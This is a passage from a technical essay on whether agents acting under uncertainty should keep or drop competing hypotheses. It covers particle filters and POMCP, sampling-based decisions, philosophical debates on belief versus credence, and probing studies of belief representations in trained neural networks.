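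Collapse avoids much of this difficulty because an agent that assumes one state is true can plan as if the state were visible, which turns a PSPACE-complete problem into a polynomial one. However, QMDP simplifies planning in the same way without dropping any hypotheses. The hardness of planning therefore justifies shortcuts in general, while the argument for dropping hypotheses depends more on the size of the belief. These are also all worst-case results, and many practical problems are much easier.

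### Particles and short lists

A particle filter replaces the list of probabilities with a fixed number of guesses about the state, called particles. If 850 of 1,000 particles put the tiger on the left, the agent gives "left" a probability of 0.85. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of particles, not the number of states. With 1,000 independent particles, an estimate near one half has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, whether the world has two states or 10^18.

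Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced a planner called POMCP in 2010 that uses particles both to track the state and to plan. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. After the agent has acted and received a real observation, the filter updates its particles as follows:

1. It picks a particle at random and runs the simulator from it with the action the agent took.
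2. If the simulated observation matches the real one, it keeps the resulting state as a new particle. Otherwise it discards that state.
3. It repeats these steps until it has a full set of new particles.

In Tiger, a "left" particle produces a sound from the left in 85% of runs, and a "right" particle does so in 15%. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, about 85% of the new particles will be "left" particles after a real sound from the left, as Bayes' rule requires.

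To choose an action, POMCP simulates many futures, each starting from a randomly chosen particle, and records the average payoff after each sequence of actions and observations. It tries promising actions more often, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Silver and Veness prove that for tasks of finite length the estimated values converge to the optimal ones if the belief is correct. The proof sets no limit on how many simulations the planner may need, so it is consistent with the hardness results.

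In practice, POMCP plays well with a tiny fraction of the hypotheses. The version of Battleship used to test it has about 10^18 states, so even 100,000 particles cover at most one ten-trillionth of them. POMCP still sank all the ships more than 50 moves sooner on average than random play. A simpler planner with the same kind of particles but no search tree did nearly as well, which suggests that the particles and basic simulations provided most of the gain. The tree mattered more in a partially observable version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states, where, without expert hints, POMCP averaged 260 points and the simpler planner averaged 130.

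POMCP compares less favorably with planners that use the whole distribution. On a rock-sampling task with 247,808 states, POMCP scored 20.0 with one second of computation per move, while a full planner scored 21.6 after about 1,000 seconds of preparation. POMCP matched that score with four seconds per move. With 7.4 million states, the full planners could not run, and POMCP scored 15.3.

A filter can also drop every particle for the true state by chance, which researchers call particle deprivation. Suppose a filter for Tiger has 20 particles, and the tiger is on the right. The first two sounds both come from the wrong side, which happens 2.25% of the time.

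| Sound | Particles left / right | Correct belief in "right" |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 / 10 | 0.50 |
| Left | 17 / 3 | 0.15 |
| Left | 20 / 0 | 0.03 |
| Right | 20 / 0 | 0.15 |
| Right | 20 / 0 | 0.50 |
| Right | 20 / 0 | 0.85 |
| Right | 20 / 0 | 0.97 |

After the second sound, each new particle has a 3% chance of placing the tiger on the right, so there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 does. If none does, the filter can only simulate worlds in which the tiger is on the left. When a sound comes from the right, the filter keeps the runs in which a tiger on the left produced that sound, and it still gives the left a probability of 1, which is wrong. The only sign of the error is that refilling the set takes about 133 runs, because 85% of them don't produce the sound that was heard. If a real observation is impossible under every particle, such as a hit on a square where no particle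 has a ship, the filter never finishes.

With 1,000 particles, the chance of losing the right side after the same two sounds is less than one in a trillion. But larger sets also lose hypotheses over time. The ships in Battleship don't move, so the filter can only copy layouts it already has. Even when an observation rules out nothing, drawing a new set at random from the old one leaves out about 37% of the layouts. Silver and Veness warn that particle deprivation can occur late in a long task.

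Their remedy is to add altered copies of existing particles after every real move, one for every 16 simulations. In Battleship, an alteration swaps ships of different sizes or moves up to four ships, and the filter accepts the result if the layout is legal. In Pac-Man, an alteration moves one or two ghosts to a random place, and the result must fit the last observation. In Tiger, this would mean copying one of the 20 "left" particles and moving its tiger to the right, which makes the belief in "right" 1/21, or 4.8%. If the draws match their expected proportions, the agent then recovers, because three sounds from the right raise that belief to 22%, then 62%, then 90%.

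The repair makes the belief less accurate because the altered copies don't come from the correct distribution. A filter that adds one altered copy after every sound never has more than 20 of its 21 particles on the same side, which is a belief of about 0.95, so an agent that waits for a belief of 0.97 would listen forever.

An agent that uses a top-k list deliberately drops all but the k most likely states and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the dropped states had a total probability of δ, this changes the belief by 2δ in the distance used for the single-decision bound, so the agent's expected loss on its next choice is at most 2δ times the range of rewards. In Tiger, an agent whose list holds 99% of the probability therefore has an expected loss of at most 2.2 points on that choice.

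Such a list works well when a few states hold most of the probability, but it can be badly biased when they don't. Suppose a machine has thirty independent parts, each with a 10% chance of being broken. The most likely state, with a probability of 4.2%, is that every part works. The next thirty most likely states each have one broken part. A list of these 31 states holds 18% of the probability and implies an average of 0.77 broken parts, but the true average is 3. If the agent instead draws 31 states at random, its estimate is correct on average, with a standard error of about 0.3. Random samples can miss a particular state, but they don't systematically favor states in which nothing unusual has happened.

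### One sample per decision

An agent may need very few samples when it only has to choose an action. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) compared an ideal reasoner with one that draws a few states from the same distribution and picks the action that is right in most of them. They wanted to explain why people's answers match Bayesian predictions on average, even though each person seems to consider only one or two possibilities.

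Take a choice between two actions, exactly one of which is correct, and let p be the probability that the first is correct. The ideal reasoner picks the likelier action. A reasoner with one sample picks the first action with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so it is right with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this accuracy averages 2/3, while the ideal reasoner is right 3/4 of the time. The table extends the calculation to more samples. The last column is for a case where acting takes ten times as long as drawing a sample, a correct choice earns 1 point, and a wrong one earns nothing.

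| Samples per decision | Share of correct choices | Points per 100 units of sampling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 4.8 |

The first sample raises accuracy by 17 percentage points and the next two together add only 3, so the agent scores more by moving on to the next decision. Vul and colleagues think a ratio of about ten is realistic for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis takes a few hundred milliseconds. If a wrong answer loses a point, they find that one sample is best at any ratio below about ten. If a wrong answer loses nothing, they say sampling is worthwhile only at a ratio of at least 2, though the formula above gives 3. With as many as 32 options, one sample is still best over a wide range of sampling times.

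The result depends on every mistake being equally bad. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, in which a revolver has one bullet in six chambers. A reasoner that draws one sample overlooks the bullet five times in six, and one that draws ten still overlooks it 16% of the time. In Tiger, an agent that draws one sample after one sound and then opens a door has an expected payoff of −18, compared with −6.5 if it acts on the most likely state. Vul and colleagues suggest drawing dangerous states more often than their probability warrants, but the agent then needs some idea of which states are dangerous before it samples them.

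The analysis also leaves out the option of waiting. It covers only payoffs for which making some choice is always better than making none. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 2, even the ideal reasoner should decline to choose when its best option has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. A reasoner with one sample cannot recognize those cases. The analysis assumes that samples are exact and independent, but a particle filter's samples are correlated, so several of them may be only as informative as one exact, independent sample. The conclusion would also change if p were usually near 0.7, where extra samples help most.

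Some evidence suggests that people draw more samples when the stakes are higher. Vul and colleagues reanalyzed 25 experiments in which participants repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. They inferred the number of samples from how often people chose the likelier outcome, and found that it rose with the money at stake (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). However, the experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody observed the samples directly.

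A reasoner of this kind uses one hypothesis for each decision and can draw a different one for the next, so it still needs a distribution to draw from. The argument therefore supports acting on a single hypothesis, but not deleting the others from memory.

People often use only the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling. Murphy and Ross (1994), in *Predictions from Uncertain Categorizations*, showed participants sets of simple figures that several children had supposedly drawn. They then described one feature of a new figure and asked which child had probably drawn it and how likely it was to have a second feature. They varied how common the second feature was in the other children's drawings. In most experiments, participants' predictions barely changed, which suggests that they considered only the child they had picked.

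Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ann drew a figure and a 40% chance that Ben did, and half of Ann's figures are black. The probability that the figure is black is 0.30 if none of Ben's are black and 0.70 if all of them are. Someone who thinks only about Ann answers 0.50 in both cases. Murphy and Ross's participants could say they were unsure who had drawn a figure and still ignore that uncertainty in their next answer.

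### Plain belief and degrees of confidence

Philosophers have a parallel debate about whether people need plain beliefs, such as "the store is open", in addition to credences, which are degrees of confidence. Richard Jeffrey thought credences might be enough. In 1970 he wrote that Frank Ramsey, a pioneer of the theory of credences, had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief, and he invited others to show him what of value was left (quoted in Staffel, *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*).

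Jeffrey had also removed one apparent need for plain belief, the idea that an agent has to accept an observation as fact before it can learn from it. His rule for uncertain evidence is

P′(A) = Σᵢ P(A | Eᵢ) · P′(Eᵢ)

where the Eᵢ are the possible observations and P′ is the new probability. Suppose red pills are safe 90% of the time and other pills 20%, and a glimpse in poor light makes someone 70% sure that a pill is red. The probability that it is safe is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and at no point does anyone have to assume that the pill is red.

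Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, argue that reasoning with credences alone would take too much work. In their example, Renzo has to return a DVD before the store closes. One train costs $3 and gets him there on time. Another costs $2 but has a 50% chance of not stopping there, in which case he pays a $5 fine. The expected costs are $3 and $4.50. If he also considers a 0.0001 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another, he has four cases instead of two. The expected costs become $3.0003 and $4.5002, so he still takes the $3 train. Each further yes-or-no possibility doubles the number of cases, as in the belief over K unknowns.

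Renzo also can't stop to calculate which possibilities are safe to ignore, since that calculation would raise the same problem. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people need automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain claims as true. On their account, having such a disposition is at least part of believing something. The disposition must also give way when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, Sarah's friend tells her that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, and she serves it to a guest without questioning this. If the guest has a severe peanut allergy and one of the other sandwiches is peanut butter, she serves tuna instead, though her evidence is the same.

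Ross and Schroeder reject the view that believing something just means being confident enough to act on it. Renzo could be 99.99% sure that the scanner will accept his ticket and still work through all four cases. He would then act as if his ticket will work without taking it for granted. Similarly, an artificial agent that assigns a high probability to a hypothesis saves computation only if it stops considering the alternative.

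Staffel points out that dropping a hypothesis properly can also take a lot of work. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.48 that a tennis match is in New York, 0.48 that it is in Boston, and 0.04 that it is in Los Angeles. The chances of rain in those cities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overall chance of rain is 0.772. If she ignores Los Angeles and raises the other two credences to 0.5, she gets 0.8, which is close enough for most purposes. But raising those credences takes the same calculation as learning for certain that the match isn't in Los Angeles, and such calculations are NP-hard in a large web of connected beliefs. If plain beliefs exist to save effort, managing them this way doesn't serve that purpose.

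Staffel concludes that people manage their beliefs with methods that take less effort but can leave those beliefs inconsistent. In the tennis match example, if the person drops Los Angeles without adjusting her other credences, she gets a 0.768 chance of rain, which happens to be closer to the correct figure than 0.8. But she also gets a 0.192 chance of no rain, and the two add up to only 0.96. Kinney, in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, accepts that the adjustment is as hard as exact updating and proposes a different account of how beliefs save effort. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, doubts that plain beliefs exist to save effort and argues that they help people coordinate with each other.

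Staffel's puzzle matters much more when an agent's probabilities are implicit in a large network of dependent facts than when the agent has a short list of states, whose probabilities it can rescale with one division per entry. Jeffrey's position avoids the puzzle because an agent without plain beliefs has none to manage, but his rule requires many conditional probabilities. He showed that an ideal reasoner could do without plain belief, whereas Ross and Schroeder's argument is about reasoners with limited time. It seems right for such reasoners to merely ignore a hypothesis, provided they can return to it.

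### Getting a dropped hypothesis back

The defenses of dropping hypotheses all depend on the reasoner being able to recover them. Sarah stops taking her friend's word for granted when the guest has an allergy. Staffel describes people switching from a plain belief back to a credence when the consequences of an error become serious. Vul and colleagues' reasoner draws new samples for each decision, and Silver and Veness's filter keeps restoring discarded possibilities. A reasonable test is therefore whether the agent can restore a dropped hypothesis when the evidence or the stakes change.

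An agent can often tell from new evidence that it should reconsider the hypotheses it dropped, because the observations become hard to explain under those that remain. A change in the stakes doesn't show up in the observations. For example, the sounds stay the same if the penalty for opening the tiger's door rises from 100 to 1,000. To notice that it should reconsider in this case, the agent needs to have stored only one number, the total probability δ of the hypotheses it dropped. If it could lose up to L points by ignoring them, reconsidering them is worth at most δ · L. At a lead of two sounds in Tiger, δ is 0.03, so this limit is 3.3 points with the original penalty and about 30 with the higher one.

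The agent also needs a record from which it can rebuild the belief. A complete log of actions and observations grows by one entry per step, while a full belief over thirty binary unknowns has about a billion entries from the start. An agent with a log can act on one hypothesis most of the time and rerun its filter with new particles when the check triggers a rebuild. If updating the full belief takes one second per step and rebuilding it takes fifty seconds, this saves time as long as the agent rebuilds less than once every fifty steps. If the agent replaces the log with a summary of its conclusion, it can no longer rebuild the belief.

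An agent that relies on such a summary may act on outdated information. The model Jev chooses among options in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning, so that an agent can call it at every step. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Jev selected records without error from inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell to between 53% and 80% when the answer depended on sixteen successive updates about one user. When given an out-of-date summary of the state, Jev followed it. Yang and colleagues conclude that checking the state requires a model that reasons, so an agent that uses Jev for speed needs a slower component to decide when the summary is no longer safe to use.

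## Do latent states already contain the belief?

If a network trains on many situations that look alike but differ in something it can't observe, it gets the lowest loss by weighing the possibilities as Bayes' rule would. An agent that relies on a network with a few hundred activations therefore may not have dropped most of its hypotheses, even though the network can't store a separate probability for each of a billion states.

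### Why training favors Bayesian updating

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out this argument for meta-learning, in which a network with a memory trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The argument is easy to follow in a version of Tiger where the network only listens and predicts the next sound:

1. For each training game, a program places the tiger at random and generates a series of sounds. The network receives the sounds but never the tiger's location.
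2. Before each sound, the network outputs a probability q that it will come from the left. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the sound that followed.
3. In the games whose first sound came from the left, the second sound also comes from the left 74.5% of the time. The average loss on that prediction is −0.745 · ln q − 0.255 · ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.745.
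4. A Bayesian listener gives the same answer. After one sound its belief in "left" is 0.85, so it predicts another left sound with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745.
5. At each step the network receives only the latest sound and its own memory, so the memory has to carry everything from earlier sounds that the best prediction needs.

In general, if θ is the hidden fact and x₁, x₂, … are the observations, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is

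P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | θ, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

This averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each prediction by its hypothesis's current probability. Nobody has to calculate those weights during training, because the training games already contain each continuation in the right proportion. In Tiger, we can calculate the belief from the prediction q, since q = 0.15 + 0.7b, where b is the belief in "left".

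Training can give a network only a weak incentive to keep both hypotheses, though. A network that treated "left" as certain after one left sound would predict another left sound with probability 0.85 instead of 0.745, which raises its average loss on the next sound from 0.568 to 0.605. After two left sounds, the correct probability is 0.829, and treating "left" as certain adds only 0.002 to the average loss. A network that stops training slightly early could easily fail to learn such small differences, yet treating "left" as certain after one sound lowers the payoff by 12.7 points if the agent then opens a door.

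Ortega and colleagues illustrate the result with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the best predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, and it predicts heads with probability (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). They trained a network of 20 LSTM cells, a common type of recurrent unit, on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted the network's memory in two dimensions, the points formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts, and the sequences "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" led to nearly the same point.

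A network can also be trained for reward instead of prediction. It then estimates the value of each action from its memory, and training gradually shifts from random actions to those with the highest estimates. The estimates still average over the hidden fact in the same way, but the memory only needs enough information to estimate action values. That may be much less information than the belief contains, as with Tiger's plan graph.

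The argument assumes that the network has reached the lowest possible loss. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", because the network may be too small or training may settle on a worse solution. They also assume that the true situation is among those in the training distribution.

### How much value does an imperfect latent state lose?

Subramanian and colleagues addressed the case of imperfect training in 2022 with the idea of an approximate information state. *AURA* (2026), a paper on memory for robots, restates their definition. Let z be the agent's compressed memory of a history h. It is an approximate information state with errors ε and δ if, for every history the agent can reach and every action a, it meets two conditions:

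|E[R | h, a] − r̂(z, a)| ≤ ε

d(P(z′ | h, a), P̂(z′ | z, a)) ≤ δ

These conditions relax the two requirements for a sufficient agent state by allowing some error. The reward r̂ predicted from the memory must be within ε of the expected reward given the full history, and the predicted distribution of the memory's next value, z′, must be within δ of the true distribution. The distance d can be any of several distances between distributions, such as total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

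If the agent plans as though these predictions were exact, Sinha and Mahajan give the bound on what it loses compared with the best policy that uses the full history:

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · [ε + γ · δ · ρ(V)]

V is the value function the agent calculates from its memory, and ρ(V) measures how much V varies. With total variation, ρ(V) is the difference between the highest and lowest values of V. In the repeated Tiger game with γ = 0.95, the best achievable value is about 19.4 when the agent has no idea where the tiger is and 28.4 when it knows. For an agent whose values are nearly right, ρ(V) is therefore about 9. If the agent's reward predictions are off by at most 0.1 points and δ is 0.01, it loses at most 40 × (0.1 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 9), or about 7.4 points.

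That is a loose limit, but McAllester and Singh's general bound multiplies the belief error by 9.6 million in the same game, while this one multiplies δ by about 340. Much of the improvement comes from using the actual range of values. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) quotes an earlier version, for the error in the agent's value estimates, that uses only the largest possible reward r̄:

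error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + 2 · γ · δ · r̄ / (1 − γ)²

With r̄ = 100, a δ of 0.01 alone allows an error of 760 points. The paper goes on to derive a tighter version.

Neither condition refers to the hidden state, so an agent can work towards both without knowing what the hidden states are. *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how the two errors can serve as training losses for a network. But training usually lowers the average error, while the guarantee depends on the largest error. If a memory's reward prediction is off by 10 points after one history in a hundred and exact after the rest, its average error is 0.1 but its ε is 10, so the bound allows a loss of 400 points.

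The definition also doesn't require the memory to hold several hypotheses. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) applies the same framework to agents that act on a single estimate. If that estimate predicts rewards and its own next value well enough, the agent can drop the other hypotheses under this theory.

### What researchers found inside trained networks

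In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the Bayesian argument on 14 small tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten tasks, a network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as a coin toss. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They trained ten networks per task on episodes of 20 steps, and the networks' results were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents.

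Mikulik and colleagues compared the memories of a trained network and a Bayesian agent by giving both the same inputs. They then trained another network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, and checked whether the translated memory produced the right outputs. Translation from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well, so the network's memory contained the information needed to produce the Bayesian agent's outputs. Translation in the other direction was less reliable, which they think is because the network stores unnecessary detail. For example, a Bayesian coin predictor stores only the counts of heads and tails, so its memory is the same after "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads". The network may store a different vector for each sequence, and the counts don't contain enough information to determine which vector to produce.

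These tasks have simple optimal solutions, and the networks were trained on the same kind of uncertainty they later faced. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied networks trained only for reward on navigation tasks. They estimated the mutual information (the number of bits one variable provides about another) between a network's hidden vector and the correct belief, and compared it with the network's reward at different stages of training.

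| Task | What makes it hard | Correlation between information and reward |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, corridor of 50 | Remembering a sign seen at the start | 0.82 |
| T-Maze, corridor of 100 | The same, for longer | 0.53 |
| T-Maze, corridor of 50, 30% random moves | The sign and an uncertain position | 0.55 |
| Mountain Hike | Noisy altitude readings and movement | 0.59 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | The same, with an unknown starting direction | 0.60 |

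The highest correlation is the weakest evidence about competing hypotheses because it comes from the T-Maze without random moves, where an agent that remembers the sign and counts its steps knows exactly where it is. The correct belief always gives one state a probability of 1, so the task tests memory and the agent has no alternatives to keep. The last three tasks do involve uncertainty. In the Varying Mountain Hike, rewards rose sharply as the shared information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. But both quantities tend to rise during training, so the correlations don't prove that better beliefs caused the higher rewards.

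The clearest evidence that a latent state can hold several hypotheses comes from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict sequences from hidden Markov models, which are machines that emit symbols as they move between hidden states. One of these machines, Mess3, has three hidden states. A belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points for the correct beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

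To look for this pattern, Shai and colleagues used a linear probe. They recorded the network's activations a after each sequence, calculated the correct belief b, and chose a matrix W and a vector c to make the squared error of this estimate as small as possible:

b ≈ W · a + c

The 64 activations in the last layer reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the data also recovered it in the rest. When the beliefs were shuffled so that each sequence had the wrong one, the probe put every point near the center of the triangle, so a flexible fit can't explain the result. A network that kept only the most likely state would have put every point in a corner.

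A second process shows why a network trained to predict the next symbol can keep more information than that prediction requires. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. A network that forgets the first bit can predict the second just as well, because the second is random, but it then can't predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the beliefs decoded from the network matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the next-symbol predictions, the R² was only 0.31. The probe found the whole pattern only when it read all the layers together.

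*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) confirms the Mess3 result for the final layer and describes how the network gets there. Partway through the network, after attention combines information from earlier symbols, the activations form a different fractal that doesn't match the correct beliefs. Attention builds this fractal by adding up a contribution from each past symbol, with less weight on older ones, whereas a Bayes filter updates one belief symbol by symbol. So the network can end with the correct belief without following the filter's steps.

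### The poker model

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, studied this question in poker, where most of the relevant cards are hidden. They trained a model with the design of GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. The simulated players had different styles and based their bets partly on estimates of their chances. The researchers then trained probes to read the rank of a player's hand (such as a pair) and its equity (the probability that it will win) from the model's activations.

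A linear probe identified the rank about 80% of the time, and a small neural probe about 98% of the time. But the rank follows from that player's cards and the cards on the table, so it isn't a belief about anything hidden. Equity is closer to such a belief because it depends on the cards the opponents might hold. The neural probe's equity estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, accounting for about 35% of the variation.

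This supports a weaker claim than the Mess3 experiment does. Equity is a single number, and different beliefs can produce the same number. A player with a 50% chance of winning may be sure the opponent has a middling hand, or may think the opponent has either a very strong hand or nothing. An agent that kept only the 50% couldn't distinguish these cases, though it might want to bet differently in each.

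The signal for equity was also strongest in the early layers and faded after about the fifth. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers keep mainly what is needed to predict the next token. Another possible reason is that the early layers still hold the visible cards in nearly their original form, and the neural probe computes some of the odds itself. The researchers note that their data are synthetic, that hands such as flushes appear too seldom to probe, and that the results may not carry over to other domains.

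### What a probe can't show

The main weakness of probing is that a network may not use the information that a probe can decode. In an extreme case, Mikulik and colleagues found that the memories of untrained networks could often be translated into Bayesian statistics about as well as those of trained ones. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history to a different state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts of heads and tails even though the network has learned nothing. They therefore also required the outputs to match.

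A linear probe is a stricter test than a neural one because it can compute less itself. Suppose a network for Tiger stores only d, the number of left sounds minus the number of right ones. A neural probe can learn to convert d into the belief, so it can output accurate probabilities that the network never computed. A linear probe can't do this exactly, because d values of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to beliefs of 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97, which don't lie on a straight line. If a linear probe recovers the probabilities accurately, the network has probably computed them itself, though this doesn't show that they affect what it does next.

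To find out whether an agent uses a decoded belief, a researcher has to change the agent's activations and watch its behavior. In Tiger, a researcher could wait until the agent is about to open a door, shift its activations so that the probe reads 0.5 instead of 0.97, and see whether the agent goes back to listening. If it opens the door anyway, the decoded belief wasn't guiding its choice. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether their transformers use the beliefs for updating. Some agents do act against beliefs that a probe can decode from them.

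A failed probe isn't conclusive either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that perfectly predicts the process with the third bit but has no linear representation of the beliefs. Researchers also need the correct beliefs to fit a probe. These are easy to calculate for a process with three to five hidden states, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable for larger ones. In realistic settings such as natural language, the full belief would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so the network would have to compress any belief it held. The small experiments don't show which hypotheses would remain.

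### How the alternatives get lost

Lambrechts and colleagues added variables to their tasks that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the networks' hidden vectors gradually shared less information with the correct belief about these variables and more with the correct belief about the variables that did affect the reward. This change continued long after the agents had reached the best possible reward.

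Forgetting is efficient as long as the reward stays the same. But like a plan graph, a memory trained for one set of payoffs may not suit another. An agent trained on the one-door Tiger game with a penalty of 100 never has to represent a lead of four, which it would need if the penalty rose to 1,000. It hasn't been trained to update its memory beyond a lead of three, so it may or may not keep counting correctly.

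A latent state can also be wrong when the task differs from the training set. Suppose an agent trained with hearing that is 85% accurate moves to a building where its hearing is only 65% accurate. After two sounds from the left, its memory still corresponds to a belief of 0.97, but the correct figure is 0.78. If it follows the rule of two and opens the right-hand door, its expected payoff is −14.7 instead of 6.7. A Bayes filter with the old accuracy would make the same mistake, but its operator could fix it by changing one number. The network would need retraining, unless accuracy varied enough in the original games for the network to learn to infer it from the sounds.

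Experiments give mixed evidence on how well learned updating carries over to unfamiliar histories. In examples from Mikulik and colleagues, networks trained on 20-step episodes still did well over 30 steps. Lambrechts and colleagues replaced some of their agents' actions with random ones, which produced histories the agents wouldn't normally encounter. The hidden vectors still contained information about the belief, but less of it as the actions became more random. Both tests changed the histories but not the rules of the task, so they are milder than a test that changes how accurately the agent hears.

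The training loss can also push a network towards averaging. Suppose a ball rolls out of a robot's sight and ends up 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, with equal probability. If the robot's network learns to predict a single position by minimizing squared error, its best prediction is the mean, as in the control problems with quadratic costs. This is the midpoint, where the ball never is. If the network instead gives each position a probability and trains on log loss, its best prediction is 50% for each side.

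A network that predicts the average of two positions may still keep both in memory, since it may need both if a later glimpse can rule one out. But if such glimpses are rare in training, keeping the positions separate does little to reduce the loss. Bagaria, Sebastian and Patel (2026), in *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models*, tried to prevent this kind of merging in a robot controller by adding a random variable to its learned belief, so that different draws could lead to different predicted futures. They write that this "prevents collapse to a single averaged future". The robot's success rate was 32.5% without the belief module and 77.5% with it, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the random variable from that of the rest of the module. Other designs give each hypothesis its own vector.

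A latent state can hold several hypotheses at once, as the points inside the Mess3 triangle show, but a network keeps alternatives only to the extent that its training made them useful. A developer who wants the network to keep them can train it on tasks where they matter. In Tiger, the developer could vary the penalty from game to game and tell the agent what it is. An agent whose memory stops counting at a lead of three would then lose points whenever the penalty was 1,000, so training would favor a longer count.

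## Does keeping hypotheses separate inside a latent memory help?

A single vector can hold several hypotheses, as in the Mess3 experiment, but separate vectors might be easier to train because the network can learn one rule for updating a hypothesis and apply it to each. A network with one long vector has to learn to update all the hypotheses together without mixing them up. Only experiments can show whether this matters, and their results have depended heavily on how well researchers trained the ordinary networks used for comparison.

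### Learned particles

Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, built an agent called DVRL that learns by trial and error and stores its memory as a set of particles. In a planner such as POMCP, a particle is a guess about the state in the simulator's own terms. In DVRL, it is a vector h whose meaning the network learns, together with a random variable z and a weight w. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its particles as follows:

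1. It draws a new set of particles from the old one, in proportion to their weights.
2. For each particle, it draws z from a learned distribution q, which takes the new observation into account.
3. A recurrent network computes the particle's new vector from its old one, h, and from z, a and o.
4. The particle's new weight is w = p(z | h, a) · p(o | h, z, a) / q(z | h, a, o).

Here p is the agent's own learned model of the world. A particle gets a high weight if it made the latest observation likely, and dividing by q corrects for the agent using that observation to draw z. A second recurrent network then processes the particles one at a time and combines them into a single vector, which the agent uses to choose its action.

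In one test, an agent walked along a mountain ridge for 75 steps with noisy readings of its position. At the highest noise level, DVRL scored 11.4 points more on average than an ordinary recurrent agent. But this task doesn't require keeping rival hypotheses, because all the noise is Gaussian and each move adds to the position. As in the linear control problems, an agent that tracked only the mean of the belief could have done as well as one that tracked the full distribution. DVRL also scored slightly higher when the readings were exact, so some of its advantage had nothing to do with uncertainty.

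The second test used ten Atari games in which the screen went blank half the time. DVRL did significantly better than the recurrent agent on five games and significantly worse on one. In Pong, for example, DVRL averaged 18.2 points and the recurrent agent 6.3. Igl and colleagues write that DVRL "consistently" outperformed the recurrent agent, which overstates these results. They varied the number of particles in one game, ChopperCommand, and found that a single particle was not enough.

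The best evidence for separate hypotheses from this period comes from prediction tasks. Ma, Karkus and colleagues (2019), in *Particle Filter Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the memory vector of an LSTM with up to 30 weighted vectors. To make rare hypotheses less likely to disappear, their network doesn't draw new particles strictly in proportion to their weights. It draws particle i out of K with probability

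q(i) = 0.5 · wᵢ + 0.5 / K

and then divides the particle's weight by q(i), so that the belief stays correct on average. Suppose there are two particles, with weights of 0.97 and 0.03. An ordinary filter that draws two new particles loses the second hypothesis 94% of the time. With this rule, it loses it 54% of the time.

Ma and colleagues tested the network on ten real datasets, including air-quality readings, stock prices and news articles. The classification results, averaged over the datasets, show the effect of adding particles:

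| Memory | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM, with the same activation function | 86.3% |
| 1 particle | 85.9% |
| 5 particles | 87.6% |
| 10 particles | 91.3% |
| 30 particles | 93.3% |

With one particle, the design does no better than an ordinary LSTM, so the gain comes from using many particles. Ensembles of separately trained LSTMs, with as many members as the network had particles, did substantially worse on most datasets, so averaging more predictions doesn't alone explain the gain.

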